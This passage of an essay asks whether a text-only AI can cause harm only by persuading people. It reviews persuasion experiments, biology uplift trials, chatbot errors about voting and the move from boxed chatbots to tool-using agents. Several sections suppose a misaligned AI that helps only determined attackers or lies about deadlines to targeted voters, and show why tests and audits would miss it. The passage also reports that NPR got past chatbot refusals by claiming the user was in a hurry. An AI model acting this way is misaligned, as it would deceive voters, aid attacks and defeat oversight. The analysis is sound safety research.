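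The techniques seem to have had opposite effects, so a count that adds them all together could easily predict nothing. Conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change in beliefs and behaviour. Those in which the model blamed or disparaged another group, or cast doubt on the participant's sources of information, tended to change beliefs more.

Fear and guilt may not have put anyone off. A model might turn to guilt when its ordinary arguments are failing, in which case guilt would appear most often in conversations that were already going badly. The researchers can't rule this out because they did not assign techniques at random. The automatic count did well on clear examples, but it matched human judgements only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

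The simplest explanation is probably that ordinary advocacy produced most of the effect. Under the non-explicit instructions, about 91% of replies contained none of the eight techniques, and the model still got more people to change sides and agree to sign than the cards did. Manipulation may have mattered in the health experiments, where the explicit instructions raised the share who changed sides from 41% to 55%. But the researchers did not count techniques in those conversations, so it is unclear which techniques, if any, caused the increase.

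In the policy experiments, a perfect filter for these eight manipulative techniques would have left most replies unchanged, and probably most of the model's influence intact. Screening a text-only system's answers for manipulative language may therefore not be enough to make it safe.

### When the AI has no audience or no aim

The petition and DeepMind experiments both paid people to discuss a subject with a model that pressed for a particular outcome. Two experiments from November 2026 each removed one of these conditions.

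Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. For some, it argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the policy, the hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

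The chatbot never mentioned basic income to four in ten people in the hidden campaign. This explains only part of the difference, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot's remarks about basic income were also short, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open campaign. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time. People exposed to the hidden campaign were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

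Velez and colleagues measured opinions, not actions, but their result is relevant to oracles. An oracle that answers chemistry questions and occasionally mentions its own freedom is closer to the hidden campaign, which had little effect, than to an open conversation with a gatekeeper about release. But the chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained, and a more capable system might find better opportunities to persuade.

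In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.5 with instructions to give advice but no preferred outcome. Participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with the model, some with another participant and some with nobody. People found the model much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but those it advised pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none. The differences in pledges could easily be due to chance.

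The model endorsed what people already wanted to do in 87% of conversations. When it named a sum to donate, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. The model seems to have adapted its advice to each person, which left their choices roughly unchanged. This fits the idea behind the oracle designs that an AI's goals matter as well as its persuasiveness. The result also shows that people's ratings of how convincing an adviser is can be a poor guide to its influence.

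### From cheap acts to costly ones

The acts in these experiments were lawful and required at most a few minutes or a few pounds from participants. Many served causes most people would consider good. Nobody had to break a promise, risk their job or put anyone in danger.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) comes slightly closer to such situations. In the study, 22 people chatted for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. These numbers are small, and the two partners recommended different apps, but the result suggests that an AI can build trust over several days and then use it to get a favour. The researchers could not ethically test whether people would hand over real money.

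People also say they follow AI advice on serious matters. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had sought advice on these subjects said they had followed it. The figure was still more than 60% when an automatic grader classed the advice as high-stakes. But these people had asked for advice on a problem they had chosen, so this is mostly reliance and not persuasion in the narrow sense. They may also have overstated how often they followed the advice, since 59.5% of a control group that had only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed the model's advice. The study did not experimentally vary the stakes, which Luettgau and colleagues say would be ethically very challenging.

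No experiment from 2026 seems to have tested whether an AI can talk people into making a large sacrifice or doing something dangerous or forbidden. The closest evidence on forbidden acts is a 2024 experiment by Leib and colleagues, cited by Maier and colleagues, in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether a person or an AI had written it. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on acts with higher stakes than signing a petition, but their examples are vaccination, dieting and which news people consume, all far less serious than releasing a dangerous AI.

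The petition results can't fill this gap. A firm supporter who hasn't signed may need only a reminder and a link, but a lack of those isn't what stops a gatekeeper from opening the box.

Some harmful acts, though, feel easy and permissible to the person doing them. The man who ate bromide bought it cheaply and legally. The DeepMind health experiments offered a similar purchase, and the AI got hardly anyone to buy who would not have bought after reading the cards. A bank run also consists of lawful withdrawals that each take a few minutes, and a depositor who is already nervous is much like a supporter who hasn't yet signed. An AI that could prompt one in five such depositors to withdraw their savings might do serious damage if it could get enough of them into a conversation about the bank at around the same time.

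## Biology trials, in which the user already wants the help

Someone who has already decided to do harm doesn't need persuading, but may need help, such as a plan or an explanation of why their last attempt failed. A text-only system could give them this help without changing what they want, so a test of its persuasiveness would not detect the danger. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom raised this problem in 2012, when they warned that an oracle's owners could misuse true answers.

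When a user already wants help with something dangerous, the model doesn't need to persuade them, though they may have to talk it into answering because developers train chat models to refuse such requests. Much of the research on this danger concerns biology, where making a weapon has traditionally required rare expertise.

### What an uplift trial measures

In an uplift trial, researchers give all the volunteers the same task and access to the internet, but let only some of them use AI. The volunteers don't want to hurt anyone, and researchers could not ethically ask them to make a weapon, so they choose harmless tasks that require similar skills. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless marker substance.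 The study used practical work because untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge.

Like a would-be attacker, these volunteers already want to succeed at the task. A trial can therefore measure how useful a model is to a willing person, but not how many people would be willing to use that help for an attack.

Early trials found that language models gave people little help. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 made their answers about creating biological threats at most slightly more accurate. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model. But the models soon improved, and by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

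### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests.

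Participants attempted five tasks that drew on the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, explains that the chosen virus can't replicate by itself, which makes it safer to study. It is also generally considered easier to make than influenza. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

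| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main result, in the last row, is that four people completed all three core tasks with language models and five did so without them. This difference could easily be due to chance.

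The models seem to have helped most with growing cells, where people who used them also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059), but it was among those who attended at least 35 sessions (80% compared with 63%, P = 0.025). This is weak evidence, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks on both sets of participants, and one of those tests might well be significant by chance.

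The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weak evidence because nobody reaches a late step without completing the earlier ones, so a few people who started well can raise the figures for several steps at once. In an analysis they designed after the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered people somewhat or more than doubled their chances.

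The trial was also too small for such difficult tasks. When planning it, the researchers had assumed that 19% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40% with them. So few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed one that nearly doubled the number of people who succeeded.

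Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' ability to complete complex laboratory work, but may have given them a modest advantage. They suggest that novices often couldn't recognise a wrong answer or didn't know what to ask next. Participants with and without access to the models rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access came to think less of the models, while those without it became more convinced that the models would have helped.

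The result surprised most experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions made beforehand by 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with good forecasting records. Their median forecasts were that 12% of participants would succeed without models and 27% with them. They also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After they learned the result, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, they would put the chance at 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in laboratory skill would therefore roughly double their original estimate, presumably because an outbreak depends on much besides skill.

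### Bad advice and unskilled hands

One explanation for the result is that practical skills are hard to learn from text, in which case better models might not help much. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice also held people back. The paper, by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reanalysed the Active Site trial using participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks.

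To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with models who requested any materials as having chosen correctly. But the notebooks showed that many had requested wrong pieces as well as right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used pieces and a method that could have worked. Since 12 people succeeded, the success rate for the practical work was up to 41% (12/29), rather than the 21% (12/56) implied by the original count.

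The higher figure may overstate an average novice's chances, since people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Even among these 29, more than half failed. But developers can correct bad advice by improving the model, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes.

SecureBio researchers Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest form of biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial doesn't settle this. Most participants failed at tasks meant to represent basic skills, but they had only eight weeks, and those who used AI had 2025 models.

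### Large uplift on written tasks

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), also published in February 2026, found much larger effects. It tested people on a computer instead of in a laboratory. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions over two months, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with a technical background and programming experience were each assigned to one of these conditions and typically completed one coding or problem-solving task. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

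Language models made people about three and a half times as accurate on average, raising accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Its 95% interval was 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

| Test | Average score, internet only | Average score, with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% |
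| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% |
| DNA design by coding | 17% | 78% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58% | 53% |

On the first two tests, novices with models also beat experts with only the internet, who scored 22% and 31%. But the models often did better alone. On a molecular biology test, for example, they scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. The novices sometimes made the answers worse, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Here, the novices' judgement mostly reduced the quality of the help, although having a person read and judge everything a system writes is supposed to be a safeguard.

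The study's abstract reports that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information (which has both beneficial and harmful uses) despite the models' safeguards. This figure comes from an automated analysis of what participants wrote about their work and counts everyone who didn't indicate difficulty. Some may have met a refusal without mentioning it, or asked only questions that the safeguards allowed. The figure is reason to doubt that safeguards in mid-2025 stopped many people, but it doesn't show that nine in ten could have obtained instructions for a weapon.

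### Why the results differ

The choice of models doesn't explain much of the difference. Participants in both studies had access to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The models in the laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, which should, if anything, have made them more helpful.

The difference between the tasks explains more of the difference in results. On a written test, a participant can copy the model's whole answer, but in a laboratory they still have to carry out the advice, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful help. Zhang and colleagues also measured average scores, which rise whenever people get a few more questions right. The main measure in the laboratory trial rose only when someone completed three difficult tasks, so it could miss much partial progress.

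The participants also differed in their experience with language models. Some in the written study had experience testing models and writing prompts for them, although they were novices in biology. Most people in the laboratory trial had only a four-hour introduction to using the models.

Long-Form Virology was the only written test on which models didn't help, possibly because the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper the task was based on. Models may therefore have helped on other tests mainly by finding the right information. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the models refused some requests and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

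### Evidence from later models

No one seems to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used the models of 2026. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, explains why such evidence arrives late in a post for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, but setting up the Active Site trial took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, and Active Site plans to repeat its own.

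Reflection AI makes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a written trial that found no significant difference between its Beam model and Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. With only 20 participants, the trial could have detected only a very large difference. It also compared Beam with another model rather than with the internet, so both models might still give people substantial uplift over the internet. Reflection AI's laboratory trials are still under way.

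Other developers now treat their models as dangerous enough to need special protection. In June, Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put all three new models in the company's "High" category for biological and chemical risk. In September, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

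These are cautious judgements based on several kinds of test, and they don't include a success rate to compare with the 5.2% from 2025. But given these judgements, that figure is a poor guide to current models.

### What the text-only interface bought

A chat model that can only write text leaves the physical work to its user, who has to find materials, a place to work and enough time, and needs some practical skill. The Active Site trial provided the laboratory and materials, and participants who attended every session spent 156 hours there. About 94% of them still didn't complete the core tasks. An attacker would also have to obtain equipment and supplies without alerting the sellers.

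This protection comes from the difficulty of the work, whereas the persuasion claim relies on the user's reluctance. Someone working from a textbook would face the same difficulties. The protection also shrinks as more of the work moves onto a computer, where a model can do it and the user can copy the result.

Developers can add protection by making the system refuse to answer. A text-only interface makes refusals easier to enforce, because a classifier can check everything before the user reads it, but refusals don't require one. They also deny help to ordinary users. Claude Fable 5 launched with safeguards that blocked nearly all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced how often this happened by about 85% in the company's tests, partly so that people could get help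 with things like understanding symptoms and laboratory results.

According to Reflection AI, Beam complies with 81.5% of harmless requests and refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful ones on average, so it still answers about one harmful request in nine. Because people can download and modify the model, its developer can't ensure that every copy keeps refusing. One company's refusal may only delay a determined user if another capable model will answer the same question.

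### Whether the harm belongs to the human

Defenders of the persuasion claim can reply that if someone uses a chatbot's answer to make a weapon, the user causes the resulting harm. We don't usually say that a chemistry textbook's author poisoned someone because the murderer had read the book. On this view, the claim should cover only harms that the AI system itself aims at.

The debate about boxed AI was largely about systems with goals of their own, and stopping such a system may require different measures from stopping a malicious user. Anthropic assesses the risk of biological misuse separately from the risk that its model acts on bad goals. The two partly overlap, however, because the company's tests for misaligned behaviour include cooperation with human misuse. In those tests, Mythos 5.1 cooperated somewhat more readily than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.

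The reply also conflates blame with causation. A pharmacist who sells poison to a customer who has announced a plan to kill someone helps cause the death without persuading anyone to kill. Likewise, if an attacker would have failed without a chatbot's help, that help was a cause of the harm, even if the attacker deserves all the blame. The persuasion claim is about how a text-only system can cause harm, and blaming the user does not make the system safer. If the claim excludes cases in which the user already wants the help, measuring a system's persuasiveness cannot set an upper limit on the harm it could do.

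Even the narrower claim seems false in principle. Suppose a public chatbot has a harmful goal and many millions of users. It could refuse most dangerous requests, as its developers expect, but answer fully whenever a user seemed determined and able to carry out an attack. It would be aiming at the harm without having to persuade anyone, because those users would already want to attack. This could happen through a text-only interface, and a test of persuasiveness would not detect it. There is no public evidence that any model has behaved this way, and Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 within the company found no overtly malicious actions.

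Accidents are also a problem for the reply. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, warns that AI may lead more hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories to work with dangerous materials. Trained safety officers supervised the participants in the Active Site trial, but someone following a chatbot's advice at home would have no such supervision. That person could release something dangerous by mistake even if neither they nor the chatbot intended harm, just as the man who ate bromide poisoned himself without meaning to.

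## Chatbot answers on how to vote, which readers take on trust

Accidents can also follow from more ordinary questions than how to grow a virus. Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, many Americans asked chatbots how to vote. Someone who asks for the last day to register already wants to register, has no opinion about the date and has little reason to doubt the reply. If the chatbot gives a date that is a week too late, they may lose their vote, even though the chatbot made no argument and met no resistance.

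Chatbot answers about how to vote are a very clear case of reliance without persuasion. A chatbot could talk someone into switching from salt to bromide, but it has nothing to talk them into when it gives them a registration deadline. Voting rules also have official answers, so researchers can count the errors.

### A test of seven chatbots

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features that answer questions with AI. The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported on the test for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

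The nonprofit's founder describes the method in its own announcement, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). Researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to the chatbots word for word. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races, on subjects from candidates' policies to voting rules.

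In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about voting procedure were outdated or wrong on some stated fact. Roughly two in five of those, or 5.9% of all the answers on procedure, contained an error that could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If the sample held equal numbers of answers from all seven products, the other four must have averaged about 7%. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, describes a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

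Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the work through an interface for software developers. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers through that interface with those on the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot answers questions about elections.

Searching the web helps a chatbot answer voters' questions only if it finds a reliable page. In tests for the midterms, Anthropic found that two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions, and took this as a sign that users would get current information. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test of more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots. The chatbots often made mistakes because they cited websites that were wrong and seemed to be partly AI-written.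 ChatGPT told a voter in Missouri about a Senate race that didn't exist.

An earlier test, from June, gave similar results. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) checked six models' answers against official sources in ten states and found that 12% of the English answers about voting procedure could seriously mislead a voter. Two answers from Meta's model gave election day as 4 November, a day late. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the national rate may be lower. They also tested Claude through the developer interface, so their results can't settle the argument between Anthropic and the nonprofit.

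When the researchers put false or misleading claims about elections to the same six models in English, none of the models agreed with the claims more than 4% of the time. A test of whether chatbots spread political falsehoods would therefore have produced reassuring results and missed the wrong dates.

### How many voters might have relied on them

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September. In the poll, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to find out how to register.

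Other figures are higher. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. The surveys may have worded their questions differently, and people may read an AI's answer without counting that as using AI. De la Fuente and colleagues report that 60% of Americans say they read AI-written summaries of search results.

If the 12% of adults who asked AI for help with how to vote each asked one question, and 5.9% of the answers could mislead them, then roughly seven in a thousand adults (0.12 × 0.059) would have received such an answer. By comparison, only two or three in every thousand voters texted by the campaign chatbot talked with it for an hour.

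Neither test followed any voters, so the number who missed a deadline is unknown. Some people would have seen the right date elsewhere or asked a friend.

### Whether reasons make people follow advice

If reliance differs from persuasion, people should sometimes follow an answer without reasons about as readily as one with reasons. *Do People Follow AI Advice* (2026) tested this with pension investment choices. Its 400 participants chose a portfolio, received a recommendation from an AI and then made a final choice. Some also received the AI's reasons.

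The reasons made no detectable difference. They moved people's final choices 0.030 closer to the recommendation on the study's measure of distance in one version of the advice, and 0.022 closer in the other. The first figure has a standard error of 0.021, so chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

But people don't seem to have followed the bare recommendation very far either. If one participant started ten points further from the recommendation than another, that gap was still more than nine points afterwards. It would have shrunk to five points if everyone had moved halfway to the recommendation, and to zero if everyone had adopted it.

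In the study, arguments added little, but the AI's word alone didn't make most people drop a plan they had just made. A voter who asks for a deadline has no earlier answer to hold on to, and is probably more like the people in Luettgau and colleagues' study, most of whom said they had followed advice they had asked for. An experiment that gave people wrong dates, with and without an explanation, would be a better test.

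### Errors that a system chooses

There is no sign that any of these chatbots gave a wrong date on purpose. But a system with the goal of keeping certain people from voting could exploit the same trust. It could answer nearly everyone correctly and give a date after the real deadline only to people whose conversations revealed where they lived and whom they supported.

Testers would struggle to catch this. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question with no account, memory or earlier conversation. This made the comparison between models fairer, but it gave the models almost no information about the user except the state. A system that lied only to people it had information about would have passed. Random checks of real conversations would also need to be very large. If a system lied in one answer in a thousand, a tester who checked 500 answers would have a 61% chance of finding no lies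 (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). Any lies the tester did find would look like ordinary mistakes, since so many answers are wrong by accident.

An outsider could also choose the errors. Bot Mutiny reports that campaigns and influence operations already write web pages for chatbots to repeat. Someone could plant a false deadline in the same way, and a chatbot with no aims of its own would pass it on to voters who would never have believed the page's author.

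But a false answer that a reader trusts can do harm only if it fits into something the reader already means to do. A gatekeeper who completely trusts a boxed AI's arithmetic can still refuse to let it out, because opening the box is obviously different from accepting a sum. The trust would be more dangerous if the gatekeeper asked the AI which of two switches turns on the lights, because the AI could name the one that opens the box.

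### Is trust just persuasion from earlier?

A defender of the persuasion claim could say that the persuasion happened before the voter asked anything. On this view, people don't trust a chatbot at first, but advertisements, its confident tone and months of useful answers persuade them to. The voter then believes the wrong deadline because of that trust, which a system that had never persuaded anyone would not have.

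An AI need not have earned its readers' trust itself. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) point out that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, reach more than two billion users, who may not realise that an AI wrote them. Those users presumably trust the summaries because they have used Google for years. A new model that took over writing the summaries would have their trust from its first day, even if it were hopeless at arguing.

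In other cases, users trust the system because its past answers were correct. Suppose a user starts with no idea how reliable a chatbot is, then checks 20 answers and finds them all correct. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance that the next answer is correct at (20 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 95%. A user who trusts the next answer has therefore drawn a sensible conclusion from evidence. This is persuasion only in the broad sense of the word, and in that sense the claim that a text-only AI must persuade humans to cause harm has almost no content.

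The formula assumes that every answer has the same chance of being right. This is roughly true of a thermometer, but not of a system that decides when to be wrong. Such a system could answer the 20 unimportant questions correctly and lie on the one that mattered. A more accurate system could also do this more easily, because people would have better reason to believe it.

The objection is stronger for a system that, like a confidence trickster, gives good answers for months only so that people will believe it later. Most people would call that manipulation, and therefore persuasion. That makes the persuasion claim true in wording, but experiments like those on political opinions would not show in advance what the system could do with people's trust, because it would not be arguing for anything while it gave correct answers.

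### Answers that a reader can check

Many of the errors about voting were easy to catch, because states publish their deadlines and looking one up takes a minute or two. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised asking questions with checkable answers, but this protects only people who check. Most people will probably check only when an answer seems odd, since someone who looks up every answer on the official site gains little by asking a chatbot. A false deadline seems no odder than a true one, and participants in the persuasion experiments hardly noticed inaccurate claims.

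States United, a US organisation that works on elections, studied nearly 1,000 chatbot answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that they directed voters to the state's official election website less than half the time. Gardner reports that only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in Spanish, so someone who reads only Spanish might be sent to the right page and be unable to read it.

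Some people also use AI to do the checking. The newsletter Anchor Change describes a poll of voters who had used AI for political information or might do so. Of these voters, 43% said they would use it to check facts. A second chatbot may catch the first one's mistake, but not if both rely on the same unreliable website.

What matters most is whether the reader can discover an error before acting on it.

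| Question | How to check before voting | When an unchecked error would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| When is election day? | The state's election website | On arriving at a closed polling place |
| Which races are on my ballot? | An official sample ballot | On seeing the real ballot |
| Which candidate at this forum suits me best? | Watch the whole forum | Perhaps never |
| Whose policies will do more for my town? | No source can settle it | Years later, if at all |

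The third question is based on a real case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, gave an AI an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidate matched him best. He could have checked the answer by watching the video, but that would have taken the hour he was presumably trying to save. Even then, he would have had only his own judgement to compare with the AI's.

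When NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, all five declined at first. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts four of the chatbots listed candidates for a liberal voter and for a conservative one. The only resistance in these conversations came from the chatbots.

In the AP-NORC poll, 10% of adults had used AI or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. Reliance is harder to separate from persuasion here than with a deadline, because a recommendation usually comes with reasons and the voter may already have leanings. Deliberate errors would also be harder to detect in a recommendation than in an election date, because anyone can look up the date, but there is no official record of which candidate suits a particular voter best.

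## Connecting chat models to tools, from 2023

Most of the chatbots that gave voters wrong dates in 2026 could search the web, so their interfaces were no longer strictly text-only. ChatGPT could only write replies to its user when OpenAI launched it in November 2022. OpenAI began connecting it to tools less than four months later.

### From plugins to agents

On 23 March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other software. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) gives the limits of language models as a reason for them. The models had only the information in their training data and could only "emit text" by themselves. That text might contain useful instructions, but "another process" had to follow them. OpenAI also said that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT's launch and that many developers were already trying similar ideas. It said a gradual release would let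 it study how people used plugins and what safety problems arose.

Twelve companies supplied the first plugins, including the travel agent Expedia and the grocery delivery service Instacart. OpenAI added a web browser and a tool that ran code. The code ran in an isolated environment without internet access. The browser could request web pages but not submit forms, a limit that OpenAI said reduced some risks without eliminating them. OpenAI connected ChatGPT to the web because people wanted up-to-date answers. Yudkowsky had warned that a real boxed AI could escape through this kind of connection, though the ChatGPT of 2023 was probably far too weak to do so.

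Outside developers joined in at once. Simon Willison, a programmer, built a plugin within a day of the announcement and described it in *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data* (2023). He knew OpenAI's models could write database queries, and his own software could already run them, so he only had to connect the two.

On 13 June 2023, OpenAI introduced a feature called function calling, which made such connections easier to build. A developer gives the model a list of functions, which are operations the developer's program can perform, such as looking up the weather. If one of them would help, the model writes text that names the function and supplies its inputs. The developer's program then runs the function (Willison, 2023) and passes the result back to the model.

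Later releases gave models more general tools. In October 2024, Anthropic released a trial version of computer use, which let a model operate an ordinary computer by viewing screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. The company said the feature was error-prone and that it wanted early feedback from developers. A month later, Anthropic published a common standard for connecting models to files, databases and other software, saying that isolation from data was holding back even the best models. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent (a system that carries out a task through a series of actions) that used a web browser to fill in forms and order groceries. OpenAI said it would save people time and bring businesses new customers. In July 2025, the company added an agent with its own virtual computer to ChatGPT.

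Writers on boxed AI had proposed isolation as a safeguard. In these announcements, it is mostly a defect in the product.

By late 2026, agents were so common that researchers mentioned them only in passing. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) say in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that they used AI, mainly Claude, to write code and to launch and monitor their experiments. Long and Paulo (2026) also had Claude write the code and run the experiments for *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*.

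### Release without an argument

Customers asked for chat models to be connected to tools, and the developers had commercial reasons to agree. The debate about boxed AI was about whether an AI could talk a gatekeeper into releasing it, but nothing in the developers' announcements suggests that a model asked or argued for tools.

No single gatekeeper controlled whether chat models were connected to tools. OpenAI offered plugins, other companies built them, and users chose which ones to switch on. OpenAI also sold developers access to its models through a programming interface, so any customer with modest programming skills could already pass a model's output to another program. A gatekeeper at OpenAI who refused to allow plugins might have delayed the company's own product, but could not easily have kept every customer from building something similar.

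Kaj Sotala, an AI risk researcher, had complained about this gap in the debate five years earlier. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, observes that the usual story has developers who want to keep an AI strictly under control and an AI that wants to break free. This had led to much discussion of whether confinement would work, and to far less about whether anyone would want to keep an AI confined. Sotala gives five reasons why its creators might release an AI voluntarily:

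- it would be profitable, or competitors would otherwise get ahead
- they are criminals or terrorists
- they think that confining it is wrong
- they are confident that it is safe
- they are desperate, for instance because they are dying and hope it can save them

Of the reasons for connecting chat models to tools, competition best fits the history since 2023, though confidence probably also played a part. Competitive pressure is especially hard to resist where speed matters. A trading firm whose staff approve every order will lose to one whose software trades within a fraction of a second.

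Sotala also describes an AI that stays in its box but is in control anyway. Officially, it only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, so no employee will risk being blamed and losing their job by going against it. The AI therefore doesn't need tools or much skill at arguing.

One reply to the complaint is that researchers who worked on oracles never expected anyone to keep them confined for long. They hoped that a careful group would have the only such system for a few months and could use it to make the world safer before others caught up. Even if that is true, the papers on confinement contained little about this plan, and a reader could easily conclude that secure confinement would be enough.

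The history is also limited as evidence, because developers connected models they considered reasonably safe and might be more careful with a system they believed was trying to escape. The AI-box experiment was about a gatekeeper who already has that suspicion, so the history of plugins doesn't show how such a person would behave. It does suggest that many systems will never have such a gatekeeper, because their developers will see no reason to appoint one.

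ChatGPT's answers were useful, which convinced many people that it would be even more useful with tools. This was persuasion only in the broad sense that a good dishwasher persuades its owner to buy another, and a test of how well a model argues would not have predicted it.

### When a program reads the text

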